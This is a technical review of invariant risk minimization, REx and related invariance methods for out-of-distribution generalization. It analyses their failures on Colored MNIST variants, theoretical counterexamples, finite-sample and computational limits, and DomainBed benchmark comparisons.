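IRM rejects $X_2$ because its best coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. This difference is so small that, with about 500 examples per environment, it is only twice its standard error. If the noise variances were 100 and 200, the coefficients would be 0.995 and 0.998, and it would take about 4,800 examples per environment for the difference to be twice its standard error.

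The penalty weight $\lambda$ also matters. With squared-error loss, the best predictor from $X_2$ alone has a total risk of about 1.9 over the two environments and an IRMv1 penalty of about 0.71. The causal regression has no penalty but a total risk of 30, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than that of the $X_2$ predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 40.

If $X_2$ copied the label without noise, the margin would vanish. The best coefficient would be 1 and the risk would be 0 in every environment, so both IRM and REx would accept $X_2$ even though it is an effect of the label. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) would report it as a cause. Something close to this can easily happen in practice when patient records include the drug a doctor prescribed after the diagnosis. The drug may predict the diagnosis almost perfectly at every hospital, but taking it doesn't cause the disease.

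### Why low risk favors non-causes

The ERM term in IRM's objective normally rules out a predictor that ignores its input, but the closing dialogue of the IRM paper gives an exception. Let $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and fully determines it, yet the only stable linear rule gives $X$ a weight of zero, because positive and negative values cancel. A more flexible model could represent the square, so Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to be more likely to succeed with high-capacity models.

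Among stable predictors, IRM and REx favor the one with the lowest risk, whether or not its features cause the label. An effect of the label carries information that the causes lack, so if the effect is stable, including it usually lowers the risk.

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, work out which variables the best stable regression uses. Their starting point is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the label. It consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. They then define a "stable blanket":

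1. Find the direct effects of the label on which some environment intervenes.
2. Remove those effects and everything downstream of them.
3. Among the remaining variables, take the smallest set that makes the rest useless for predicting the label.

If no environment intervenes on the label, a regression on the stable blanket has the lowest squared error of all regressions whose predictions stay valid in every environment. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket when there are no interventions, and contains only the label's direct causes when the environments intervene on every other variable. When they intervene on only some of the other variables, it can also contain effects of the label.

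A variation on the chain adds a second effect, $X_3 \leftarrow Y + N_3$, that no environment disturbs. All the noise variances are 1, and the environments shift $X_2$ by different amounts. The regression on the cause alone has a risk of 1. Including $X_3$ gives the best stable predictor, $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_3$, which has a risk of 0.5 in every environment. It is the right choice for forecasting if $X_3$ stays undisturbed, but its weights are not causal effects, since changing $X_3$ does not change the label.

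The stable blanket is still some evidence about causes, because it always contains all the direct ones. A variable in the Markov blanket but not in the stable blanket therefore can't be a direct cause. Instability is more informative than stability here because it can rule a variable out, whereas a stable variable may be either a cause or an undisturbed effect.

Pfister and colleagues applied the idea to protein levels of 3,939 genes in mouse livers, with diet as the environment. They looked for genes related to Hmgcs1, which helps make cholesterol. Their method recovered many of the known cholesterol genes and separated the relations that held across diets from those that changed. They say they aim for stability and don't necessarily attempt "the ambitious task of inferring causality". A gene in the stable group could act on Hmgcs1 or respond to it.

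### Stability without a causal graph

The stable blanket is a subset of the measured variables, so it isn't much use when the inputs are pixels. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, allow any function $h(X)$ of the input. They define an invariant feature without reference to causes, as an $h(X)$ for which $P(Y \mid h(X))$ is the same in every environment, and they look for the invariant feature that carries the most information about the label.

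They prove that predicting the average label given $h(X)$ minimizes the worst-case risk if $h$ is invariant and satisfies the controllability condition. This condition requires that, for every environment, the set of environments contain a modified version in which $h(X)$ has the same distribution but the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and lighting in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen, so that only the animal's appearance identifies it.

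Which feature is the best stable one depends partly on the set of environments. If the set is too small, the background can be part of the best feature. Koyama and Yamaguchi note that this happens when every picture shows an animal in its natural habitat, because the background then always adds information to the animal's appearance. If the set is large enough to include pictures taken in complete darkness, even the animal's appearance is no longer invariant. An exact copy of the label also satisfies both of their conditions when no environment disturbs it, so it is the best predictor under the theorem, although it is an effect of the label.

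Color in Colored MNIST would also be a stable predictor that is not causal if it agreed with the label equally often in both training environments. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties would then be zero at ERM's solution, so all three methods would return the same predictor. Adding environments with different handwriting would make the data more varied but would not expose the color shortcut.

A real cause can also be unstable by itself, so testing the stability of one feature at a time can reject it. In an extended version of Colored MNIST, Koyama and Yamaguchi add a blue channel and flip the label 25% of the time when it is off and 75% of the time when it is on. The environments differ in how often blue is on, so the relation between shape and label changes between them, even though shape is still a cause of the label. Only shape and blue together are stable. In the worst environment, even an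 ideal rule based on shape alone gets 25% right, while an ideal rule based on both gets 75%. IRM reached 43.0%, ERM 17.6%, and Koyama and Yamaguchi's method, which penalizes differences between the environments' gradients, 59.4%.

### Hidden common causes

A feature can also be stable because it shares a cause with the label. Let air pressure $H$ drive both a barometer reading $X = H + N_X$ and the weather $Y = H + N_Y$. The best weight on the reading is

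$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathrm{Var}(N_X)}$$

With both variances equal to 1, the weight is 0.5. In a region where the pressure has a variance of 4, it is 0.8, and IRM would detect the difference. The difference shrinks as the barometer gets more accurate, and for a perfect barometer the weight is 1 everywhere. Someone would then have to move the needle to show that the reading isn't a cause, because no change in the pressure could reveal it.

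A hidden variable can also distort the weight on a real cause. Suppose $X_1 \leftarrow H + N_1$ and $Y \leftarrow X_1 + H + N_Y$, where $H$, $N_1$ and $N_Y$ are independent with variance 1. Raising $X_1$ by one unit raises the label by one unit, but regression gives $X_1$ a weight of 1.5, because $H$ tends to be high when $X_1$ is high. If the distributions of $H$ and $N_1$ are the same in every environment, the weight stays at 1.5. A method could then select the right variable and still overstate its effect by 50%. If another environment raises the variance of $N_1$ to 3, the weight falls to 1.25 there, and the cause looks unstable although its effect on the label hasn't changed.

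Bühlmann avoids this problem in his simple result by assuming that the noise in the label is independent of the label's causes. He says stability and causal structure can still be linked when there are hidden common causes, but only under further assumptions.

### How people draw the environments

When data doesn't come divided into environments, a researcher may split one large dataset to create them. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves are useless because they have the same distribution. Splitting by an arbitrary variable produces different distributions, but they warn that it "may introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest".

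The danger is greatest when the splitting variable is a consequence of the label. Suppose someone pools the two training environments of Colored MNIST and splits the images by color, which the label helped to determine. In the two-bit version, 94% of the images with a shape typical of label 1 have that label in the red environment, but only 35% do in the green one. The relation between shape and label looks very unstable, even though shape causes the label and nobody has intervened on anything.

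ERM's predictor follows color, but its IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero on these environments. It outputs the average label for a given shape and color, which is the same in both environments. Rescaling the output wouldn't improve it in either one, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The V-REx penalty is zero because the two environments mirror each other and so have equal risks. Any split by something visible in the input also leaves the IRMv1 penalty at zero, because it changes the mix of inputs without changing the distribution of labels for a given input.

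Splitting the data by color still fails when the model sees only gray images. Shape is unstable for the same reason, and a constant prediction is unstable because 85% of the red images have label 1, compared with only 15% of the green ones. Splitting by the site, date or equipment behind a measurement is usually safer, since these normally come before the label.

Even a sensible way of splitting data into environments can vary something other than the intended variable. Koyama and Yamaguchi describe a user who wants to advertise a predictor as working for all ages, but who collects each age group's data from a different socio-political group. The differences between these environments may come mostly from politics, in which case stability across them would be poor evidence that the predictor works for all ages.

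### Would more interventions settle it?

The usual reply to these examples is that they need more varied environments, and intervening on the right variable does expose the effect in the chain. For example, a third environment could have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and shift $X_2$ by 10. In a regression without an intercept, the best coefficient on $X_2$ there would be 0.17, far below the 0.952 and 0.976 in the other environments, so IRM would no longer have to rely on the small difference between those two.

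REx benefits less, because ruling out the effect $X_2$ doesn't ensure that it accepts the causal regression. Predicting from $X_2$ now has risks of 1, 1 and 101, and the causal regression has risks of 10, 20 and 10. No choice of weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives the same risk in all three environments, so V-REx produces a compromise that depends on its penalty weight.

Strong interventions also help ERM. In the version of the chain where the environments shift $X_2$ and all noise variances are 1, Pfister and colleagues calculate that ordinary regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives $X_2$ a weight of $1/(2 + V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the shifts. The weight falls from 0.5 with no shifts to 0.01 when $V$ is 98. They prove more generally that, in linear models, ordinary regression drops every variable outside the stable blanket as the interventions grow without limit. Enforcing stability is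 therefore most useful when the training interventions are weaker than those in the new environments, which is also when instability is hardest to detect.

Bühlmann shows that for linear models, the causal weights minimize the worst-case risk over all environments that leave the label's equation unchanged, however strongly they disturb the inputs. But a test can only use the environments in the data. In the known cases where ICP finds every cause, the environments disturb essentially all the variables. Bühlmann writes that these cases are "far from a complete understanding" of when ICP can do so.

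The dispute is older than machine learning. Arjovsky and colleagues place their view of causation as invariance in a philosophical literature that includes Nancy Cartwright's *Two theorems on invariance and causality* (2003). *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) cites the philosopher James Woodward, who allows for degrees of invariance between a universal law and an accident. The paper stresses that a model can be invariant to some changes but not others. It also cites the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy forecasts. A relation between economic variables may hold for years and then change when a government tries to exploit it, because people adapt to the new policy.

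These positions are closer than they first appear. A relation that survives every relevant intervention on a feature is a good candidate for a causal one, and the examples above are consistent with that. But they undermine the assumption that whatever differences happen to exist between a few datasets are equivalent to those interventions.

Another reply is that the REx paper aims for generalization, not causal inference, so choosing $X_2$ in the chain can be a success. This is a fair defense, but the reason to expect a causal predictor to survive arbitrary interventions on the inputs doesn't apply to a predictor that is merely stable. Someone who uses the effect needs a separate reason to think that nothing will disturb it.

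Bühlmann takes a position in between. He says that stability-based methods provide a "diluted form of causality" when their stricter assumptions fail, and argues that their results can still be more useful than those of ordinary regression. One of his examples is predicting how disabling one of 21,326 genes would affect the flowering time of a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, using only data from unmodified plants. A method that ranks the genes somewhat better than regression would help biologists decide which experiments to run first, even if many of its causal predictions were wrong. The experiments would then test those predictions.

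### Evidence for a causal claim

Such an experiment intervenes on the candidate feature and measures the label. In the chain with $\sigma^2 = 10$, setting $X_1$ to 0 in ten trials and to 10 in ten others raises the average label by about 10, with a standard error of 1.4. For the same intervention on $X_2$, the expected difference is zero, with a standard error of 2. These forty trials are enough to distinguish the cause from the effect, whereas detecting the instability of $X_2$ without intervening took about 500 examples in each environment. Random assignment also protects against hidden common causes, because the assigned values are independent of them.

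Testing whether color affects an image's label requires showing a recolored digit to an annotator. Running a network on the digit only tests whether the network uses color, and a network can ignore a feature that influences annotators or rely on one that doesn't.

Where experiments are impossible, knowledge of how the data arose can partly substitute for them. A prescription written after a diagnosis can't have caused it, however stable the correlation. It also helps to know which variables differ between the environments and why. If hospitals chose their scanners for reasons unrelated to their patients, comparing hospitals is close to running an experiment on the scanner. A relation that holds across scanners has then been tested against changes in the scanner, but this doesn't show whether it would hold if the tumor were changed.

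## How the methods can miss the stable feature

IRM and REx can fail to select a stable feature even when one exists. Kamath and colleagues found a simple example by changing the noise in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. In their version, shape differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. Color differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. Shape is stable and predicts the label better in training, so this task looks easier than the original, where color was the stronger signal.

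The table compares the best predictors under each objective, with half the squared error as the loss and unlimited data. "Ideal IRM" is the original constraint. "Scalar IRM" is the version that IRMv1 approximates, in which the classifier can only rescale the prediction.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on color | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
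| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scalar IRM relies on color more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. The published figure for ERM is 0.28, but recalculating it from the published predictor gives 0.30, which doesn't change the order. The first three predictors all give outputs with the same sign as shape, so they are all 90% accurate in every environment and differ only in confidence.

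### What rescaling cannot detect

The extra solution follows from a short calculation. Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights on shape and color. Shape's correlation with the label is $c = 0.8$, and color's correlation $d_e$ is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The IRMv1 gradient is zero in environment $e$ when

$$a^2 + b^2 + 2abc\,d_e = ac + b\,d_e$$

Subtracting one environment's condition from the other's leaves $b(2ac - 1) = 0$. If $b = 0$, the predictor is either zero or $0.8$ × shape, as expected. Otherwise $a = 1/(2c)$, and substituting this into the condition gives

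$$b^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4c^2}$$

With $c = 0.8$, this gives $a = 0.625$ and $b = \pm 0.33$. The solution with positive $b$ is the scalar IRM predictor in the table. Comparing its outputs with the average labels shows why it passes the test.

| Shape and color | Output | Average label, 20% color errors | Average label, 25% color errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| shape +1, color −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

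The output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. Multiplying every output by the same number would reduce one error and increase the other, and the two effects cancel in both environments. Ideal IRM rejects this predictor because a classifier that could adjust each output separately would reduce both errors. Kamath and colleagues show that a linear classifier with more features would not help, because IRM would accept exactly the same predictors as with the scalar classifier.

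The extra solution exists only if $c$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, so shape must be wrong less than 14.6% of the time. There is a mirror-image case for shapes that are wrong more than 85.4% of the time. In the original task, $c$ is 0.5, which would make $b^2$ negative, so Colored MNIST could not have exposed this flaw. With logistic loss, a similar solution appears when shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time. Whenever the solution exists and shape is imperfect, $a$ is above 0.5 and $b$ is below 0.5, so the sign of the output still follows shape. In this family, the flaw therefore affects the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy.

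Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't remove the solution. For a fixed predictor, the gradient is a linear function of color's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. Extra environments can only change which of the admissible predictors has the lowest training loss. The predictor that relies on color has the lowest loss when color's average error rate is below about 29%. Its mirror image, with a negative weight on color, has the lowest loss above about 71%, and the predictor based on shape has the lowest loss between those rates.

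Increasing the penalty makes the model rely more on color. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves from ERM to scalar IRM, and the weight on color rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

REx does better here, at least in its exact form. The following is arithmetic and not a published result. The risk of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$R_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + a^2 + b^2 - 2ac\right) + b(ac - 1)\,d_e$$

The risks are equal only if $b = 0$ or $a = 1/c$. The lowest risk is 0.18 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, so exact REx selects $0.8$ × shape. Scalar IRM's solution has $ac = 1/2$ and a nonzero $b$, so its risks are unequal. Because they differ by only 0.017, V-REx's objective is lower for $0.8$ × shape than for that solution only if the penalty weight $\gamma$ exceeds about 610.

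Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on colored digits with these noise levels, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method. IRMv1's test losses were about the same as ERM's, whereas on the original task they had been much lower than ERM's. For both methods, the network with the best training objective did about as well at test as always predicting zero. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM, but here it only lost its advantage. It did do worse in a network that processes the gray image and the color in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit model, most clearly when color was the stable feature.

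### A choice between two stable features

Even ideal IRM can choose badly when there are two stable features. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, each of two features takes the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. But the label's relation to the pair varies between environments, so IRM can use either feature but not both.

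The distribution of $X_1$ is fixed, but $X_2$ is zero with probability $\frac{1}{3} + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between $-\frac{1}{6}$ and $\frac{1}{3}$. A value of zero carries no information about the label. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. But in a new environment with $\theta$ close to $\frac{1}{3}$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero.

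Of these two predictors, only $0.3X_1$ has the same risk in every environment, so REx should in principle prefer it. But if $\theta$ is −0.1 and −0.05 in the two training environments, the risks of $0.3X_2$ are 0.461 and 0.4655, and V-REx would prefer $0.3X_1$ only if $\gamma$ exceeded about 2,700. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would also give the right choice. No features can meet that condition when the share of each label differs between environments.

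### Too few environments

The two-bit model has only one spurious feature. With several, some combination of them may look stable even though each one is unstable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) determines how many environments are enough to rule this out in a classification model with Gaussian features.

An example with two spurious features and two environments shows the problem. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and all the features have independent noise of variance 1. The stable feature's mean equals the label. The means of the two spurious features are 1.5 and 0.5 times the label in one environment, and 0.5 and 1.5 times the label in the other. Each spurious feature is three times as strongly related to the label in one environment as in the other, but the mean of their sum is twice the label in both, so the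 best classifier on the sum is also the same in both. The error rates below are calculated from this example.

| Features used | Error in training | Error if the spurious means change sign |
|---|---|---|
| stable feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| sum of the spurious features | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| stable feature and the sum | 4.2% | 71.8% |

All three classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest training risk. A third environment with spurious means of 1 and 0 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there would be 1.

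The general condition is exact. Let $d_e$ now stand for the number of spurious dimensions and $E$ for the number of training environments. In the linear case, apart from degenerate choices of means and variances:

- If $E > d_e$, every predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint and isn't constant uses only stable features, and the best stable predictor minimizes the objective.
- If $E \le d_e$, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has strictly lower risk than the best stable predictor.

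With ten stable and ten spurious dimensions, this theorem therefore requires 11 environments for IRM, compared with 13 in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem. Unlike theirs, it also establishes that IRM fails with fewer environments than it requires.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when $E \le d_e$, some predictor satisfies the constraint while using only spurious features. If the labels are not too unbalanced, it makes fewer errors than the best stable predictor in any environment where its combination of spurious features separates the two labels more clearly than the stable features do. The sum in the example above is such a predictor. In their simulations, these predictors usually kept their advantage until the number of environments approached the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of stable ones.

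They also trained IRM on simulated data with three stable and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the stable features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label didn't change. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed, although with exactly six it occasionally found the stable solution. With more than six, it did far better than ERM after the reversal. Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

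The lower bound on the number of environments assumes that the spurious means are linearly independent, so that each environment changes the spurious features in a new direction. If the environments only strengthen or weaken all the spurious means together, with equal variances, two environments can be enough. In Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations, a single number scaled the noise in all ten effects, which may explain why IRM estimated the causal weights well from only three environments.

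REx can fail in the same ways. In the example, the sum has the same error rate in both environments, so it meets REx's requirement of equal risks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if $E \le d_e$ and the spurious noise has the same variance everywhere, some predictor that uses spurious features has a lower V-REx objective than the best stable predictor at every penalty weight. If the variances differ, they can still construct a predictor that uses only spurious features and has equal error rates, and it beats the stable predictor when the spurious combination is informative enough. They don't prove that more than $d_e$ environments guarantee success for REx.

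### A classifier that switches outside the training data

In the linear case, each new environment can rule out some spurious combinations. A nonlinear predictor can behave one way near the training data and another way elsewhere, and Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to construct one that looks stable in training:

1. Draw a ball in the space of spurious features around the mean for each label in each training environment.
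2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features only.
3. Outside the balls, use all the features, as ERM would.

When there are many spurious dimensions, the balls can contain almost all the training data and still miss almost all the data from a new environment. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1 and balls of radius 14.1, a training example lies about 10 from its own mean, and by the theorem's bound fewer than four in a million fall outside the balls. If a new environment's mean is 14.1 from a training mean, its examples lie about 17 from that training mean, so they usually fall outside that ball. If the new mean is at least this far from every training mean, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every new example. It can then be wrong more than 97% of the time if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough.

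This adds very little to IRM's gradient penalty, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the share of training examples outside the balls. The V-REx penalty shrinks in the same way, so the result also applies to REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that for IRM to work, the training environments would have to cover the space of possible environments, and that ERM or group DRO should then do just as well.

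The proof shows that the objectives can't exclude this predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. To find it, a network would have to learn to switch at a boundary where it has almost no training data. The construction also requires new inputs that look different from the training inputs. In the two-bit model, all four combinations of shape and color appear in training, so there are no unseen combinations on which a predictor could behave differently. IRM's success with the reversed colors is therefore compatible with the theorem.

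### Representations that do not overlap

The IRM constraint applies only where the representations from different environments overlap. Guo and colleagues point out that a network could avoid it by learning to recognize the environment. Suppose 90% of the labels are 1 in one environment and 10% are 1 in the other. A representation that outputs only the environment takes a different value in each, so there is no overlap and the constraint does not apply. Predicting the more common label in each environment gives an error rate of 10% in both, so this representation would also satisfy REx.

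Their dataset, CMNIST+, has these label proportions and three colors. Label 0 is mostly red in both training environments, while label 1 is mostly green in one and mostly blue in the other. A number $\rho$ sets how reliable these pairings are. At test time, the labels are balanced and red mostly appears with label 1. The researchers selected the network with the lowest validation loss on the training environments, without using test data.

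To fix this, they add a term that pushes the representations of images with the same label toward the same distribution in every environment. This penalizes representations that reveal the environment. They measure the mismatch in two ways, with a kernel distance (MMD) and with an adversary trained to predict the environment. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
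|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Adversarial matching alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with MMD matching | 67.1 | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| IRM with adversarial matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Gray images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The adversarial version improves on IRM by about 12 points at $\rho = 0.8$ and 13 points at $\rho = 0.85$. At $\rho = 0.9$, all three IRM methods do about as well as guessing. The improvement seems to require both parts, since adversarial matching alone performs close to ERM.

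The logic about overlap is sound, but CMNIST+ is a poor test of it for two reasons that follow from how the dataset is built. First, color doesn't fully reveal the environment. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best guess of the environment from color is right about 88% of the time, so the representations still partly overlap.

The more serious problem is that shape can't be stable in IRM's sense. If 25% label noise made shape equally predictive in both training environments, between 25% and 75% of the images in each would have label 1, but the actual shares are 90% and 10%. If the recipe draws images by label after the flips, a shape typical of label 1 has that label 96% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. The mix of shapes for a given label stays the same, and the added term rewards this. Part of the repair's gain may therefore come from replacing IRM's kind of stability with one that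 suits the dataset better.

Guo and colleagues tried balancing the labels within each environment as a fix, but accuracy did not improve. After balancing, the environment no longer helps predict the label, but color still predicts the label well in training.

### When the stable feature determines the label

When a task has no label noise, as when people label clear photographs, the stable feature may determine the label completely. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) argues that stability alone is not enough in such tasks.

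Suppose we change the example of the two bits so that $X_1$ always equals the label and $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The rule that predicts the sign of $X_1 + bX_2$ is right on every training example for any $b$ between −1 and 1. Its error rate is zero in both environments, so no classifier can do better in either one and the risks are equal. If risk is measured by error rate, ERM, IRM and REx therefore score $b = 0$ no better than any other $b$ in this range. But if $X_2$ takes the values 5 and −5 in a new environment, a rule with $b = 0.3$ predicts the sign of $X_2$ whenever the two features disagree.

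The information-bottleneck fix adds a preference for representations that carry less information. In the example, $X_1$ takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of 1 bit. The combination $X_1 + 0.3X_2$ takes four values and has an entropy of 1.72 bits in the environment with 80% agreement. Both allow perfect classification in training, so a preference for low entropy selects $X_1$. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that combining such a constraint with invariance fixes key failures of this kind, and still succeeds where IRM already did when the stable features are only partly informative. They also prove that linear classification requires stricter limits on how environments may differ than linear regression does.

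*Linear Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) tests methods on six small linear problems with known solutions, one modelled on the cows and camels example. None of the three invariance methods tested, including IRMv1, solved all six. The problems contain no images, so the difficulty of recognizing shapes can't explain these failures.

### Finite samples

Most of the results so far assume unlimited data. With finite data, even a stable feature looks slightly unstable, and an exact test will reject it. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three training environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and color is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They then change the error rates slightly, so that shape is wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time. Changes of this size are ordinary sampling error, since an error rate of 25% estimated from 7,500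 examples has a standard error of half a percentage point.

Scalar IRM found the shape predictor before the change but only the zero predictor after it. The reason is easiest to see for predictors that use shape alone, where any nonzero weight on shape must equal shape's correlation with the label in every environment. Those correlations are now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so only a weight of zero satisfies the constraint.

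IRMv1 tolerates small violations if its penalty isn't too strong. With the altered rates, $0.5$ × shape has a total risk of 1.126 and its squared gradients sum to 0.000051, while the zero predictor has a total risk of 1.5 and no penalty. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300. This is well within the range people use. Kamath and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from values up to a million, following the original IRM experiment. In their calculations, the noise made little difference when $\lambda$ was small, but as $\lambda$ increased, the solution abruptly became zero.

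The penalty must therefore be strong enough to reject color but weak enough that sampling noise does not cause it to reject shape. More data raises the upper limit on the penalty weight, so the weight could grow with the sample size. Kamath and colleagues suggest instead accepting a classifier if its risk is within a small margin of the best in each environment, but they leave open how to train a network this way.

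### Computational limits

Even with enough data and suitable environments, finding the stable feature may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find it from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can if a computational hardness assumption holds.

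The construction starts with a prediction problem that has many inputs, but whose label depends only on one hidden combination of a few of them. An exhaustive search could find this combination, but by assumption no fast algorithm can. Each example then gets one additional, spurious input, equal to the label times a number that depends on the environment, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the stable feature, and two environments are enough to identify it in principle. But an algorithm that found it quickly would also solve the original problem quickly, which the assumption rules out.

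The assumption is strong. Work on planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, motivates it, but Zhou and colleagues say they do not derive it from that work. The difficulty comes mostly from the original prediction problem, which is hard even without the added input. That input is easy to spot and remove because its correlation with the label changes between environments. The result therefore shows how hard it can be to learn the stable feature at all, but provides little evidence about how hard it is to tell that feature apart from a spurious one.

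Their simulations address the practical problem more directly. With 20 inputs, four of them stable, and four environments, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method to select features with the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is easy here because there are only 4,845 ways to choose four inputs from 20, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The simulations use problems with many inputs that look almost stable, rather than the theoretical construction.

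The same paper gives conditions under which differences between environments identify the stable features in a linear Gaussian model. One sufficient condition requires more environments than spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Under further assumptions, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ here measures how strongly the spurious features shift between environments, so halving the shift quadruples the data needed. In one simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable inputs correctly selected from 20%, the same as random guessing, to 100%.

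Zhou and colleagues also report results on a version of Colored MNIST. Accuracies on it go well above 75%, so it can't have the original 25% label noise. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72% on the new environment and ERM 69%. With 2,000 images, they scored 91% and 90%. In another comparison, IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 8 points higher than ERM's when color's reliability differed strongly between the training environments. But it was also 7 points higher when color was equally reliable in both, and so as stable as shape. Most of the 8-point advantage may therefore come from another effect of the penalty.

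## Comparisons with ordinary training on natural data

On collections of natural images, IRM and REx usually score about the same as ERM, and sometimes much worse. Nobody designed these datasets around a known stable feature, so the comparisons measure only accuracy in new environments. A tie is therefore hard to interpret, because it can arise when a method fails to remove a harmful shortcut or when there was none to remove.

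### DomainBed

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Both had co-authored the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to make IRM look bad. The published version compares 14 methods on seven datasets: Colored MNIST, a set of rotated digits and five collections of pictures.

As with Colored MNIST, each environment served in turn as the test environment, and every method was tuned over 20 random settings. For the image datasets, all methods started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same random crops, flips and color changes. The study trained 58,000 networks in total. The table gives test accuracy in percent for models selected on validation data from the training environments.

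| Dataset | Environments | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| PACS | paintings, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife-camera locations | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 |

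Over all seven datasets, ERM averages 66.6%, IRM 65.4% and V-REx 65.6%. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, has the highest average, 67.5%. No method's advantage over ERM was statistically significant.

DomainNet accounts for nearly all of the deficit. On the other four image datasets, ERM averages 68.9%, IRM 68.5% and V-REx 69.0%. On DomainNet, both methods trail ERM by about seven points, but their standard errors are nearly three points, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

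The REx paper had reported a similar result a little earlier, on the four datasets that took the least compute to run. These are its figures for the three that contain pictures.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |

Only the V-REx row was new; the other two came from the first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which covered nine methods and 45,900 networks. Between the two versions, accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 67.5% to 66.5% for ERM and from 66.6% to 64.3% for IRM. A method's score can therefore change between studies by as much as the methods differ within one, so ranking the methods from either table would be a mistake.

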